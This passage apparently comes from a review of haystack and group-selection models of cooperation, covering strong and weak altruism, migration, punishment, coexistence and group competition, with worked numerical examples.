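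Rare cooperators can outreproduce defectors if the baseline number of offspring is higher. Suppose everyone has a baseline of ten offspring, and each cooperator gives up one so that the others in its group have ten more between them. A lone cooperator in a group with three defectors then has nine offspring, while a typical defector, in a group without cooperators, has ten. In the second generation, the nine cooperators help one another as well as the defectors around them, and have 96 offspring in total. The typical defector has 100 grandchildren. After the third generation, the original cooperator has 1,024 great-grandchildren and the defector has 1,000.

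In this example, rare cooperators can spread if groups disperse after three generations, but not after one or two. If nothing limits growth, their advantage peaks at 21 per cent in the ninth generation and is gone by the seventeenth. Fletcher and Zwick's claim about rarity can therefore hold even when the benefit never returns to the individual that provides it.

### When is altruism strong?

This example counts as strong altruism if the term covers any case where the cooperator gets nothing back, as in Cooper and Wallace's model. It doesn't meet Fletcher's definition, which assumes the benefit goes to the whole group and requires b/n to be less than c, because here b/n is 2.5 times c.

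The two definitions give similar results once the groups have grown. In a group of several hundred, a cooperator's own share of its benefit is tiny, so receiving that share hardly matters. The help it gets from other cooperators, many of whom descend from the same founder, matters much more. A lone cooperator's descendants never exceed a fraction 1/n of their group, so rare cooperators cannot spread at any T if b/n is less than c, just as with a whole-group benefit.

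An others-only benefit thus has to meet the condition for weak altruism, b/n > c, before rare cooperators can spread. It must also make up for the loss in the first generation, when a lone founder bears the full cost and gets no help. Two of Cooper and Wallace's three cases do not meet the condition b/n > c. With b/c = 3 and four founders, or b/c = 6 and eight founders, b/n is 0.75c, so the altruism is strong by both definitions.

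This argument assumes that individuals of the same type in the same group all have the average number of offspring. In reality, the number varies, which helps rare cooperators. Some lone cooperators have no offspring and others have several. The ones with several produce most of the next generation's cooperators, so the average cooperator lives in a group where its own type has done unusually well.

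The effect can be large enough to reverse the outcome. Suppose that groups start with four members and double in size every generation, that each newborn has a randomly chosen parent, and that the costs and benefits of cooperation change the chances of being chosen only slightly. Each group with any cooperators starts with one, so it is 25 per cent cooperators. The average cooperator's group is 34 per cent cooperators in the second generation, 38 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

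If the whole group shares a benefit of b = 3c, cooperators do better than typical defectors once this figure passes one-third. They lose 0.25c in the first generation, then gain 0.03c, 0.15c and 0.21c in the next three, so they are ahead by the end of the fourth even though b/n is less than c. If only the other members share the benefit, cooperators first lose an additional c and these gains come a generation later, so they are not ahead until the ninth generation.

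Fletcher and Zwick stress that chance is important in the evolution of altruism and that the original models, which assumed infinite populations, left it out. The calculation supports them and explains why rare cooperators might spread in a simulation of individuals but decline in equations that use only average payoffs.

Fletcher and Zwick (2007), in *The Evolution of Altruism: Game Theory in Multilevel Selection and Inclusive Fitness*, argue that strong and weak altruism behave similarly under selection. This is true within a mixed group, where both kinds of cooperator become a smaller share of the group, but the distinction still affects when groups should disperse. Only strong altruism needs groups to stay together beyond the first generation, so that the growth of cooperative groups can make up for the initial loss.

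West and colleagues define altruism by a behaviour's effects over the actor's whole lifetime, so an act that harms the actor now but benefits it more later is not altruistic. Fletcher asks what a "lifetime cost" includes, and whether circumstances that an individual can neither perceive nor control should determine if it counts as an altruist. In the pairs at the start of this section, a cooperative founder has five offspring and 25 grandchildren, where a defector in its place would have six and 16. Cooperation is therefore altruistic if only offspring count, but not if grandchildren count too.

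## Why does migration between lasting groups usually harm cooperation?

Migration between lasting groups usually harms cooperation because it brings defectors into cooperative groups and cooperators into selfish ones, which makes the groups more alike. In most models of lasting groups, cooperation survives only if very few individuals move. In haystack models, dispersal every few generations can sustain cooperation because each new group has only a few founders, so the groups differ again.

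### How quickly groups become alike

Suppose a population lives in groups of 100 and half of its members cooperate, but one group contains only cooperators. Each generation, random individuals from the whole population replace 10 per cent of every group. Even without selection, the share of cooperators in the all-cooperator group falls to 95 per cent after one generation, 74 per cent after seven and 56 per cent after 20.

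Chance works against this levelling, because some individuals in a finite group leave more offspring than others. If N is the size of a lasting group and m is the fraction of its members that are migrants in each generation, the two effects balance when the measure of unevenness used earlier, V/[p(1 − p)], reaches

R = 1 / [N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²].

The table compares this balance with the unevenness of newly founded haystack groups.

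| Life cycle | Unevenness |
|---|---|
| Lasting groups of 100, one migrant every ten generations | 0.83 |
| Lasting groups of 100, one migrant per generation | 0.34 |
| Lasting groups of 100, ten migrants per generation | 0.05 |
| Complete dispersal, 100 founders per group | 0.01 |
| Complete dispersal, four founders per group | 0.25 |

Complete mixing does not help cooperation by itself, because groups refounded by 100 individuals are the most alike of all. If four individuals found each group, the groups can grow to 100 or more before dispersal, and the next set of groups will still start with an unevenness of 0.25.

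Lasting groups can differ even more than this if migration is very rare, but the differences build up slowly. With one migrant every ten generations, groups that start identical need about 58 generations to get halfway to 0.83. If c = 0.1, selection would by then have reduced cooperators in an isolated group from half its members to 0.3 per cent.

### Extinction and recolonisation

Bergstrom reviews models of extinction and resettlement by Richard Levins (1970), Ilan Eshel (1972), Bruce Levin and William Kilmer (1974), and Scott Boorman and Paul Levitt (1980). In these models, selection favours cooperation when groups have few founders and few migrants, and selfish groups die out much faster than cooperative ones.

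A short calculation shows how these conditions depend on one another. Rogers (1990), in *Group Selection by Selective Emigration*, points out that several models of group selection lead to an inequality of the same form. As in the earlier condition for T = 1, the advantage of cooperative groups times the variation between groups must exceed the cost times the variation within them. Let e be the extra risk, per generation, that an all-defect group dies out compared with an all-cooperator group. The condition is then eR > c(1 − R). When migration is low, this becomes approximately

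e > 2Nmc,

where Nm is the number of migrants that a group receives in each generation.

If cooperating reduces an individual's offspring by 1 per cent and each group receives one migrant per generation, cooperation can persist only if selfish groups have an extra extinction risk of 2 percentage points per generation. With ten migrants, the figure is 20 points. The same rate of migration brings more migrants into a larger group, so the extra risk required rises with group size. At a migration rate of 1 per cent, it must exceed 0.4 points in groups of 20 and 10 points in groups of 500. These figures are approximate and ignore the differences between groups that arise when a few settlers start a new one, so the true thresholds would be somewhat lower.

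Maynard Smith's 1976 criterion is based on counting groups instead of individuals. A selfish group spreads selfishness when it sends a migrant into a cooperative group and the migrant's descendants take over that group. If the average selfish group does this more than once before it dies out, selfish groups multiply, much as a disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. If it does so less than once, they disappear. For example, if selfish groups last 20 generations, one successful migrant from each group every ten generations is enough for them to multiply, but one every 40 is not.

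The criterion does not include the size of the advantage that selfish individuals have over cooperators, and it treats an invaded group as selfish however slowly its cooperators decline. But that advantage affects how many migrants succeed. By a standard approximation, a single individual with a 5 per cent advantage has only about a 10 per cent chance of founding a lasting line of descendants, so a selfish group could send out about ten migrants in its lifetime for each one that succeeds. For a group of 50 that lasts 20 generations, ten migrants are still only 1 per cent of all the individuals that ever live in it.

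This view of migration remained influential. In *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013) quote a review that sets the limit on migration at less than one successful migrant for every two populations in a population's lifetime. They also quote a textbook's claim that groups must be so isolated that individuals cannot migrate at all.

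### When cooperative groups send out more migrants

Cooperative groups can gain by sending out more emigrants than other groups, even if they don't outlive them. This happens in Rogers's model, where no group dies out and all groups stay the same size. The model is close to a haystack model in which only some members leave.

A purely cooperative group produces 1 + g times as many emigrants as a purely selfish one, and immigrants fill a fraction m of the places in every group. If m is zero, the emigrants have nowhere to go and cooperative groups gain nothing. Increasing m raises the value of producing emigrants but also makes groups more alike. These effects nearly cancel. For asexual individuals that migrate to random groups, rare cooperators spread when, approximately,

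g > (2 − m)Nc.

In groups of 20 with a cost of 0.1 per cent, a purely cooperative group must send out more than 2 per cent extra emigrants if everyone moves in each generation. The threshold rises to 3.6 per cent if a fifth of the population moves, and it approaches 4 per cent when migration is very rare. In Rogers's model with random destinations, this kind of selection works best when everyone moves, whereas the geneticist Sewall Wright suggested in 1932 that it works best at an intermediate rate of migration.

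Migrants in nature often settle nearby, so distant groups can remain different. Rogers calculated that this helps only a little on a two-dimensional grid. With 10,000 groups and 20 per cent migration, the required g is about 1.6 times smaller than under complete mixing. On a ring of 10,000 groups, it is more than 800 times smaller, but the population would take 8.8 million generations to get halfway to the necessary pattern of differences between groups.

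Rogers also estimated the effect from genetic data on seven human populations. In six of them, including the !Kung of southern Africa and the people of the Åland islands, conditions for cooperation were 0.7 to 2.3 times as favourable as under complete mixing. In the seventh, a chain of settlements around the Arctic Ocean, they were 71 times as favourable, but Rogers doubted that this pattern would last long enough to matter. Partial migration of this kind therefore usually favours the same weak altruism as a haystack model with T = 1.

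### Competition among neighbours

Rogers assumed that cooperation produces extra emigrants. If the extra offspring stay at home instead, they compete with one another for the same places. Taylor (1992) examined this case in *Altruism in viscous populations*. Members of a viscous population settle near their birthplace, which W. D. Hamilton had expected to favour altruism because neighbours would be relatives.

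In Taylor's model, N females breed in each group and play the public goods game. The mothers then die, a fraction m of their offspring move to distant groups, and the native and immigrant offspring in each group compete for N breeding places.

For asexual females, R from the formula above is also the average relatedness of a mother to the offspring born in her group, including her own. Helping adds b offspring with relatedness R and removes c of the helper's own, with relatedness 1. It therefore leaves b − c extra offspring, of which a fraction 1 − m stay at home. Each one that stays takes a place from another competitor, which is also native with probability 1 − m. The total effect on the helper's genes is

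bR − c − (1 − m)²(b − c)R.

With N = 5, b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.1, R is about 0.57. The benefit to relatives is worth 1.70 offspring and the helper gives up 1, a gain of 0.70. But the extra offspring displace relatives worth 0.92, leaving a net loss of 0.22.

Substituting the formula for R shows that the result is positive only if

b/N > c.

The migration rate does not affect this condition. When more offspring stay at home, neighbours are more closely related but also compete more with relatives, and the two effects cancel exactly. The condition is therefore the same as the rule for random groups at T = 1, so only weak altruism spreads. Taylor obtained the same condition for sexual species. D. S. Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin had already found this balance in a 1992 simulation of females breeding on a grid.

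Competition across the whole population removes the last term, leaving the condition bR > c. This happens in the model of Schonmann and colleagues, where each group in a new generation descends from a single earlier group. More productive groups are more likely to become parents, wherever they are. A fraction m of all individuals then moves to random groups. The next table gives the smallest benefit that allows cooperation to spread in groups of five under weak selection.

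| Fraction of individuals that move | Offspring compete for places at home | Groups compete across the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5c | 5c |
| Half | 5c | 4c |
| One in ten | 5c | 1.8c |

Limited movement can help cooperation if productive groups can replace groups elsewhere. The life cycle in a haystack model gives cooperation a similar advantage. Several generations of reproduction within a group make its members relatives. Dispersal then sends the extra offspring into a common pool, where they compete with the whole population rather than mainly with their relatives.

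Taylor also found that helping can spread even when the helper loses much more, if the help comes just before the offspring leave. If each female has k offspring that help one another at that stage, the condition is still b/N > c, but kN individuals now share the benefit. With five females and ten offspring each, helping spreads if b is more than five times c, although a helper may get back only a tenth of what it gives up. The threshold is the same as in Wilson's 1975 model of insect larvae, and it holds at any migration rate.

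*Altruism in viscous populations revisited* (Whitlock and Van Dyken, 2011) shows that the exact cancellation in Taylor's model requires a group's effective size to equal the number of individuals in it. In nature the effective size is usually smaller, because some individuals by chance leave many more offspring than others. Relatedness is then higher than Taylor's formula implies, while the benefit is still divided among everyone present. As a result, true altruism can evolve, and it evolves more easily when fewer individuals migrate.

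Cancellation also fails if individuals are more likely to leave cooperative groups than selfish ones. In *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, Prigent and Mullon let the probability of leaving evolve separately for each possible number of cooperators in the parental group. If the probability doesn't depend on that number, they recover Taylor's condition. If offspring leave more readily when the group contains a cooperator, fewer relatives compete at home and strong altruism can spread.

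In one example, each cooperator gives up 0.3 to produce a benefit of 1, which its group of four shares equally, so it gets back only 0.25. Cooperation still often took over a population of defectors when migration was risky enough. In simulations of 125 groups, the population stayed selfish if 5 per cent of migrants died on the way. If 85 per cent died, it switched between full cooperation and full defection, and spent more time cooperating. It switched because selection does not act on responses to situations that never arise. While everyone defects, no group contains cooperators, so the tendency to leave groups that do can drift upwards by chance until cooperation can spread.

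Competition between groups can cause a similar problem if it is local. According to *The cancellation effect at the group level*, cooperative groups then compete mostly with cooperative neighbours, which are harder to displace than selfish groups. The low thresholds in the right-hand column of the table therefore depend on groups competing across the whole population.

### Cooperation that stops when it fails

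Even when competition extends across the whole population, selection favors ordinary cooperation in large groups only when migration is low. When m is small, R is close to 1/(1 + 2Nm), so bR > c requires fewer than (b/c − 1)/2 migrants per group per generation. If b = 3c, the limit is one migrant. With ten migrants, b would have to be more than 21 times c.

Schonmann and colleagues argue that these limits are so strict because most models assume that cooperators help regardless of the results. In their own model, group members play the public goods game many times in their lives. Defectors never contribute. Cooperators contribute in the first round, and after that only if a large enough fraction of the group contributed in the previous round. They don't need to recognise individuals or remember who helped.

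The critical fraction in their main examples is c/b, the point at which a contributor breaks even. With b = 3c, cooperators continue if at least a third of the group contributed. This is still strong altruism, because any cooperator would have more offspring if it became a defector and nothing else changed.

An earlier version of the work, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, gives an equation for the lowest relatedness at which rare cooperators can spread in large groups under weak selection. If H is the average number of rounds in a lifetime, the threshold satisfies

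c/b − R = (H − 1)R(1 − c/b)^(1/R).

The table converts the solutions into the largest number of migrants that each group can receive per generation.

| Rounds in a lifetime | b = 3c | b = 5c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 12 |

Repetition helps because relatives are unevenly spread among the groups. With b = 3c and 4.2 migrants per generation, only about 3 per cent of rare cooperators live in groups where at least a third of the members cooperate. These few benefit from up to 99 more rounds, while the others stop after one round and lose little. Earlier work on the same game had concluded that rare cooperators could not spread in large groups.

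These numbers depend on cooperators giving up after a single failure. If they typically take five failures to stop, 500 rounds help them only as much as 100 rounds would if they stopped after one. The result is most plausible for long-lived animals that repeatedly hunt or share food together, which are the cases Schonmann and colleagues have in mind. For a behaviour that animals perform only once, or continue whatever happens, the limit in the first row still applies.

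### Where migrants settle

In all these models, migrants join groups regardless of their type. If individuals could recognise cooperators and groups could refuse newcomers, cooperators would admit only one another, and migration would increase the differences between groups. Bergstrom describes a model of partner choice in which everyone carries a visible but unreliable label. Individuals with the same label end up together, and cooperators and defectors can coexist in a stable mixture. The sorting doesn't help cooperators when they are very rare, because nearly everyone labelled a cooperator is then a defector.

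Cooperators can also stay together because nobody moves. In a 1993 model by Bergstrom and the economist Oded Stark, farmers live along a road around a lake and play a prisoner's dilemma with their two neighbours. Each son takes over his father's farm and copies the most successful person among his father and the adjacent farmers. An arrangement of cooperators and defectors is stable if cooperators occur in runs of at least three and defectors in runs of at least two.

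Swapping two farmers shows how migration damages this arrangement. Suppose that helping a neighbour lowers a farmer's payoff by c and raises the neighbour's by b, where b is more than twice c. A cooperator from the middle of a long cooperative stretch swaps places with a defector from the middle of a long selfish one. The defector now has two cooperative neighbours and earns 2b, more than anyone nearby, so the sons on both adjacent farms copy him. The cooperator now has two selfish neighbours and loses 2c, so his son defects. The next generation around the lake therefore has three fewer cooperators.

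When groups in a haystack model break up at different times, the outcome similarly depends on where the dispersers go. If a few of them start each new group on an empty site, founding still creates new differences between groups, so the groups don't all have to disperse at the same time. If they join existing groups, they act as migrants, and defectors do more damage the earlier they arrive. With c = 0.1, if a defector joins 100 cooperators 20 units of time before their group breaks up, its descendants make up about 7 per cent of the group at dispersal. If it joins 50 units before, they make up about 60 per cent.

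## What changes when a group need not end in universal defection?

In most of the haystack models described so far, a mixed group can settle only in the all-defect equilibrium, so it loses more cooperators the longer it stays together. A group can have another stable state if, for example, cooperators punish defectors or do better than defectors when cooperators are scarce. A longer time in groups, T, can then raise the share of cooperators in a mixed group, or at least not reduce it to zero.

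### Cooperators who punish

Powers and colleagues added punishment to the public goods game. Members first contribute or withhold, and some of them then pay to harm those who did the opposite. This makes four types: ordinary cooperators, ordinary defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. Write x_c, x_d, x_p and x_a for their fractions in a group. P is the harm an individual would suffer if everyone punished it, and K is the cost of punishing if everyone were a target. (This K has no connection with Maynard Smith's.)

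| Type | Fitness |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperator | 1 + b(x_c + x_p) − c − Px_a |
| Ordinary defector | 1 + b(x_c + x_p) − Px_p |
| Cooperator who punishes | 1 + b(x_c + x_p) − c − K(x_d + x_a) − Px_a |
| Defector who punishes | 1 + b(x_c + x_p) − K(x_c + x_p) − Px_p |

In each generation, the number of individuals of each type is multiplied by one plus that type's fitness. Powers and colleagues used a common pool of N = 500, with b = 0.9, c = 0.1, P = 0.5 and K = 0.1. One per cent of individuals mutate to another type at each dispersal.

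Consider a large group that contains only punishing cooperators and ordinary defectors. Everyone receives the same benefit, so only the costs matter. A punisher pays c + K(1 − x_p) and a defector loses Px_p. Punishers therefore do better when

x_p > (c + K)/(P + K) = 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

Punishers take over a group if they start as more than one-third of it, while defectors take over if punishers start below that share. If punishers start as half of the group, they make up about 64 per cent after ten generations and 83 per cent after 20. Cooperators who never punish would fall from half to about 30 per cent over the same period.

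### Why rarer dispersal can help

The next table applies these fitness functions to a very large population whose groups each have 20 founders chosen at random. Cooperators start at 25 per cent of the population, and defectors never punish. Each entry is the cooperators' share of the pool after one cycle.

| | T = 1 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperator punishes | 24.5% | about 16% |
| Every cooperator punishes | 24.9% | about 44% |

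The share of punishing cooperators falls slightly if the groups disperse after one generation, but rises a lot if the groups last for 20. Most groups start with fewer than one-third punishers, and defectors spread in those. But some groups start above that level by chance, and in those punishers increase and the group grows faster. After 20 generations, a group that began with ten punishers and ten defectors is about 32 times as large as an all-defect group.

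For T = 1, Powers and colleagues derive the share of punishers in the whole population above which they increase:

(cn − b)/[(n − 1)(P + K)] + K/(P + K).

With five founders or fewer, punishers increase from any starting frequency. With more founders, they increase only if they start above a threshold frequency, which is about 19 per cent for ten founders and 26 per cent for 20, and approaches one-third as groups become larger.

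The full simulations also included ordinary cooperators. In one set, a quarter of the population started as punishing cooperators, a quarter as ordinary cooperators and half as ordinary defectors. Powers and colleagues ran each combination of founding size and T 100 times, and counted a run as a success if more than 75 per cent of the population cooperated after 1,000 cycles. With T = 1, cooperation reliably evolved in groups with up to 13 founders, whereas without punishment it requires b/n > c, or fewer than nine founders. The largest founding size at which cooperation succeeded rose with T.

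A long T can sustain cooperation only if some groups start with enough punishers, which becomes less likely as founding groups get larger. If a quarter of a pool of 500 are punishers, about 22 per cent of random groups of ten start with more than one-third punishers, compared with about 8 per cent of groups of 50 and between 1 and 2 per cent of groups of 100. A pool of 500 forms only five groups of 100, so usually none would pass the one-third threshold.

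These results concern cooperation that is already fairly common. A lone punisher in a large group has to punish nearly everyone and deters nobody. Powers and colleagues studied whether punishment can persist, and they cite other work on how it might first spread, for example if punishers take over a single group by chance or coordinate their actions.

### Defectors who punish

Earlier models usually let only cooperators punish. In public goods experiments, however, some people who contribute little pay to punish those who contribute more. Powers and colleagues cite evidence of this antisocial punishment in every human culture where researchers had looked for it.

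In a large group that contains only the two punishing types, each cooperator pays c + (P + K)(1 − x_p) and each defector loses (P + K)x_p. Cooperators do better when

x_p > (c + P + K)/[2(P + K)] = 0.7/1.2 = 7/12.

The article's formula for a group of any size also approaches 7/12 as the group grows, but its discussion of the simulations gives 5/12, which is the share the punishing defectors would need. The share cooperators need can't be 5/12, because in a group that starts with half of each type, cooperators multiply by 2.05 in the first generation and defectors by 2.15.

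Powers and colleagues also say they confirmed 5/12 numerically for a group in which the other three types start in equal numbers. Applying the fitness functions repeatedly to that mixture gives a threshold of roughly 0.4, so 5/12 is close to correct for four types. The threshold is lower than 7/12 because many of the other members are ordinary cooperators or defectors who don't punish. With either figure, fewer groups start with enough punishing cooperators than when the threshold is one-third.

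Antisocial punishment can stop even weak altruism from spreading. In groups of five with T = 1, b/n is 0.18, which exceeds the cost of 0.1, so ordinary cooperators would spread from any starting frequency if nobody punished. Against defectors who punish, they spread only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population at the start.

In the simulations with T = 1, the two kinds of punishment offset each other. When all four types started in equal numbers, cooperation took over in groups of fewer than nine, the same limit as when nobody could punish. When only defectors could punish, cooperation took over only in groups of fewer than seven. With a longer T, antisocial punishment greatly reduced the range of founding sizes at which cooperation succeeded, and the upper limit of that range rose less steeply as T increased. With K still at 0.1, antisocial punishment did not affect the range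 when P was below 0.4.

It is less clear why a defector would punish. An ordinary defector in the same group benefits just as much from the decline of cooperators, without losing any fitness by punishing them. Powers and colleagues suggest that punishers might gain social status, but their model does not include this benefit. The model shows how antisocial punishment obstructs cooperation when it is present, but does not explain how it originates.

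### Cooperators who leave punishing to others

Punishing cooperators face a similar problem. Ordinary cooperators contribute to the public good but not to the enforcement that sustains it, yet they still benefit from the protection that punishers provide. Economists call this second-order free-riding.

If a group contains no defectors, punishers have nobody to punish and do as well as ordinary cooperators, so mutation can gradually replace either type with the other. As long as more than a fifth of the group punishes (c/P = 0.2), a rare defector does worse than the cooperators around it. Below that level, defectors spread.

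Powers and colleagues observed this sequence in a single well-mixed population of 500 that began with only punishing cooperators. Ordinary cooperators rose towards half of the population, punishment became too rare to deter defectors, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation would have survived if every mutant had been a defector, because the punishers would have kept each one from spreading.

Small groups prevented the collapse. In the simulations with T = 1 and no antisocial punishment, punishing and ordinary cooperators persisted together even in groups of more than nine, where cooperation without punishment is strong altruism. Groups with more defectors produced fewer dispersers, which counteracted the spread of defectors within groups. Cooperation in this model therefore still depends on differences between groups, even though punishment changes the game played within each group.

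### Selection between stable states

When several stable states are possible inside a group, groups in the more productive state contribute more to the next generation or displace other groups. Economists and biologists call this equilibrium selection between groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, analysed it in a 1990 article on groups with alternative stable strategies.

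Once a group is near its cooperative state, selection within the group favours cooperators too, unlike in the usual contest between levels of selection. Selection between groups then only has to favour groups in one stable state over groups in another, rather than offset a steady loss of cooperators from every mixed group.

The difference matters most for migration between lasting groups. With Powers and colleagues' values, a large group of punishing cooperators settles at about 82 per cent punishers if defectors from outside replace 2 per cent of the group each generation, because the punishers do better than the newcomers. The group collapses only if that rate exceeds about 2.7 per cent. A group without punishers would lose its cooperators however slowly defectors arrived. This calculation leaves out ordinary cooperators, who would weaken the group's resistance over time.

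Equilibrium selection does not inherently favour cooperation. Punishment can stabilise many kinds of behaviour, and groups in the cooperative state prevail only if cooperation makes them more productive. Some groups must also reach that state, which becomes harder as the number of founders per group grows.

### Rewarding and punishing

In *Carrot or Stick* (2010), the economist Florian Herold studied a haystack model in which individuals inherit preferences and adjust their behaviour to the group they are in. Half of a group's members are proposers, who can give up something to help a partner. The other half are responders, who may want to reward help or punish a refusal. Proposers learn how responders in their group behave, and help only if doing so leaves them better off overall.

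Suppose each group has five responders, and proposers benefit from helping only if at least three responders give rewards. A responder gains 3 from being helped and loses 1 by giving a reward. In a group where proposers help, a rewarder ends up with 2 and a selfish responder with 3. But if exactly two of the other four responders are rewarders, a third rewarder gets 2, whereas a selfish responder in its place would get nothing.

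Rewarders therefore increase when twice the probability of exactly two rewarders among the other four exceeds the probability of three or four. With random groups, the two quantities are equal when two-thirds of all responders are rewarders. Rewarders spread when they are rarer than this and decline when they are more common, so the population keeps both types.

Punishers, by contrast, lose only when proposers do not help, because otherwise they have nobody to punish. If punishing also lowers their payoff by 1 and three punishers are enough to make proposers help, punishers take over completely when they start above about 27 per cent of responders and disappear when they start below that level.

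When responders can inherit a preference for either rewarding or punishing, rewarders can make it possible for punishers to spread. A few punishers cannot invade a selfish population, but rewarders can, and in this example they rise to two-thirds of responders. Proposers then help in eight groups out of nine. A rewarder loses payoff in those eight groups by giving rewards, whereas a punisher loses payoff only in the ninth. If threats and rewards influence proposers equally, punishers spread and eventually displace both rewarders and selfish responders.

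Herold notes that universal punishment doesn't always make the population better off, because it forces proposers to help even when they lose more by helping than the responder gains.

Time has a different role in this model than in that of Powers and colleagues. Herold assumes that the mix of preferences in a group stays fixed until the groups break up. The main results still hold if the mix changes somewhat, as long as preferences evolve slowly compared with how often groups disperse and re-form. Groups must last long enough for proposers to learn whom they are dealing with, but not so long that selfish responders displace the rewarders around them.

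### When cooperators and defectors coexist

A group can also avoid universal defection without punishment or reward. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a bank of snow, and both get home if either clears it. Each driver gains b by getting home and loses c by clearing the snow alone, or c/2 if both work.

| | Other driver cooperates | Other driver defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | b − c/2 | b − c |
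| Defector's payoff | b | 0 |

If b is greater than c, the best choice is to do the opposite of the other driver. In a large group whose members meet in random pairs, cooperators do better when they are rare and defectors do better when cooperators are common. The two types earn the same when the fraction of cooperators is

x = 1 − c/(2b − c).

With b = 1.1 and c = 1, a group that starts with both types moves towards one-sixth cooperators, however long it lasts. If b is between c/2 and c, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and cooperators disappear.

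Coexistence helps selection between groups because it preserves the variation that selection acts on. As defectors eliminate cooperators, the frequency of cooperators, p, approaches zero, and so does the variance between random groups, p(1 − p)/n. If p never falls below one-sixth, groups of 20 still have a variance of about 0.007, roughly 140 times what it would be if only one individual in 1,000 cooperated.

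*The efficacy of group selection is increased by coexistence dynamics within groups* tests this with equations for two types that compete for limited resources. The version described earlier, in which mixed groups lose their cooperators, sustained cooperation only with up to ten founders. The other version differs only in swapping two values, 1.9 and 2, so that selfish individuals compete slightly more strongly with one another than with cooperators. A mixed group then settles at about 17 per cent cooperators.

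After 5,000 cycles, the cooperators' share of the population was above that level at every founding size from two to 100. The extra cooperation was small in large groups, and smaller still in a version of the model where mixed groups settled at only 2 per cent cooperators. Coexistence therefore widens the range of founding sizes at which group selection has some effect, but the effect is not strong throughout that range.

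A long T also does less damage than before, because some cooperators remain in every mixed group. Groups must still disperse before their compositions converge if selection between them is to raise cooperation further. The simulations also model cooperation as weak altruism, so they don't explain how individuals could evolve to make a real sacrifice.

### How a preference for small groups can evolve

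Small founding sizes favour cooperation, but most haystack models don't explain why groups should be small. In *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it*, individuals inherit both a preferred founding size and a tendency to cooperate or defect. Those with the same size preference form groups, regardless of whether they cooperate.

The simulations followed a population of 1,000 for 6,000 cycles, with T = 5. Everyone initially preferred groups of 20, and each mutation changed that preference by one, within a range of one to 40. Group size had no direct effect on reproduction. With c = 1, the researchers compared a prisoner's dilemma (b = 0.9) with a snowdrift game (b = 1.1).

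Smaller groups can spread because the two inherited traits, cooperation and preferred group size, become associated, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Cooperators increase more in small groups than in large ones, so after some cycles a preference for small groups occurs mostly in cooperators. Individuals with that preference meet more cooperators in the next cycle and have more offspring.

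In the snowdrift game, the preferred founding size fell from the start. Each small decrease brought slightly more cooperation, because groups of 20 still contained both cooperators and defectors. The preferred size eventually approached one founder per group, so that all members of a group descended from the same individual, and cooperation spread through the whole population.

The prisoner's dilemma led to the same result, but the outcome was less certain. Groups of 19 contain no more cooperation than groups of 20 if defectors have taken over both, so selection did not favour smaller groups at first. Preferences for group size drifted up and down until mutants that preferred groups of five or fewer arose by chance. Very small groups and cooperation then spread quickly. If the initial group size had been much larger, the population might never have drifted that far.

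The researchers tested whether the association between the traits was responsible by removing it. They let individuals form groups according to preferred size but assigned cooperators and defectors to those groups from the population as a whole. Small groups still favoured cooperation, but individuals who preferred them no longer received more of its benefits in the next cycle, so neither small groups nor cooperation evolved.

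Larger groups may have advantages, such as better defence against predators. When the researchers added such a benefit, founding size still fell in the snowdrift game, although not to one. In the prisoner's dilemma it stayed large, because drift could not overcome direct selection for larger groups. They suggest that weak altruism could therefore make it easier for strong altruism to evolve, by first favouring the small groups that strong altruism needs.

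### Do competing groups stay different enough?

Human groups usually last much longer than haystack groups and exchange members, so they may differ too little for competition between them to have much effect. In a large set of simulations published in 2024, neither competition between groups nor repeated interaction within them reliably sustained cooperation on its own.

Each simulated population had 40 lasting groups of 24 individuals, and either 8 or 16 members of each group migrated every generation. Individuals played a game in pairs. One player could give any part of an endowment to the other, who received double that amount and could then give back on the same terms. Each individual inherited an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. In some versions groups also competed, and the group with more resources was more likely to win and replace the loser. The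 researchers simulated 50 populations for each of 936 combinations of assumptions.

Differences between groups accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the total variation in strategies. The earlier formula for lasting groups gives similar values of 7 per cent with eight migrants and 5 per cent with 16. Haystack groups would differ by the same amount if 14 to 25 random individuals founded each one.

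When pairs met just once, group competition supported cooperation only if migration was at the lower of the two rates, the richer group was very likely to win, and individuals migrated before they played the game. If they migrated afterwards, they carried the gains from cooperation to other groups before the groups competed. Cooperative groups also gained less if they competed only with their neighbours, as in the earlier models of local competition.

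Groups can stay more different from one another if they reproduce by splitting unevenly. In the simulations of dividing groups in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), cooperation persists despite selection against it within groups, and it reaches higher levels when division creates larger differences between the daughter groups. But that selection is very weak in these examples, so they don't show that splitting could sustain cooperation against strong selection.

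Repeated interaction failed to sustain cooperation for a different reason. When pairs in the 2024 simulations met 100 times, generous players who answered each gift with a larger one often spread at first. Once everyone gave nearly everything, selection had little effect on how players would answer small gifts, so those rules drifted. This allowed players to invade who answered small gifts with larger ones but large gifts with smaller ones. They might answer 20 per cent of the endowment with 40 per cent, for example, and 80 per cent with 70. Players who always gave less than they received then displaced them, and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation lasted only if the researchers excluded these intermediate rules from the model.

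Combining repeated interaction with group competition often produced much more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition created a cooperative state that was easily lost, and competition between groups helped to preserve it. This is another case of equilibrium selection, and it occurred even though the groups differed little. The combination often succeeded with high migration and with migration after play, but not under every set of assumptions.

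*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern among AI agents, which cooperated more with both mechanisms than with either one alone. These agents did not evolve by natural selection, so the result is little evidence for or against the explanation in humans.

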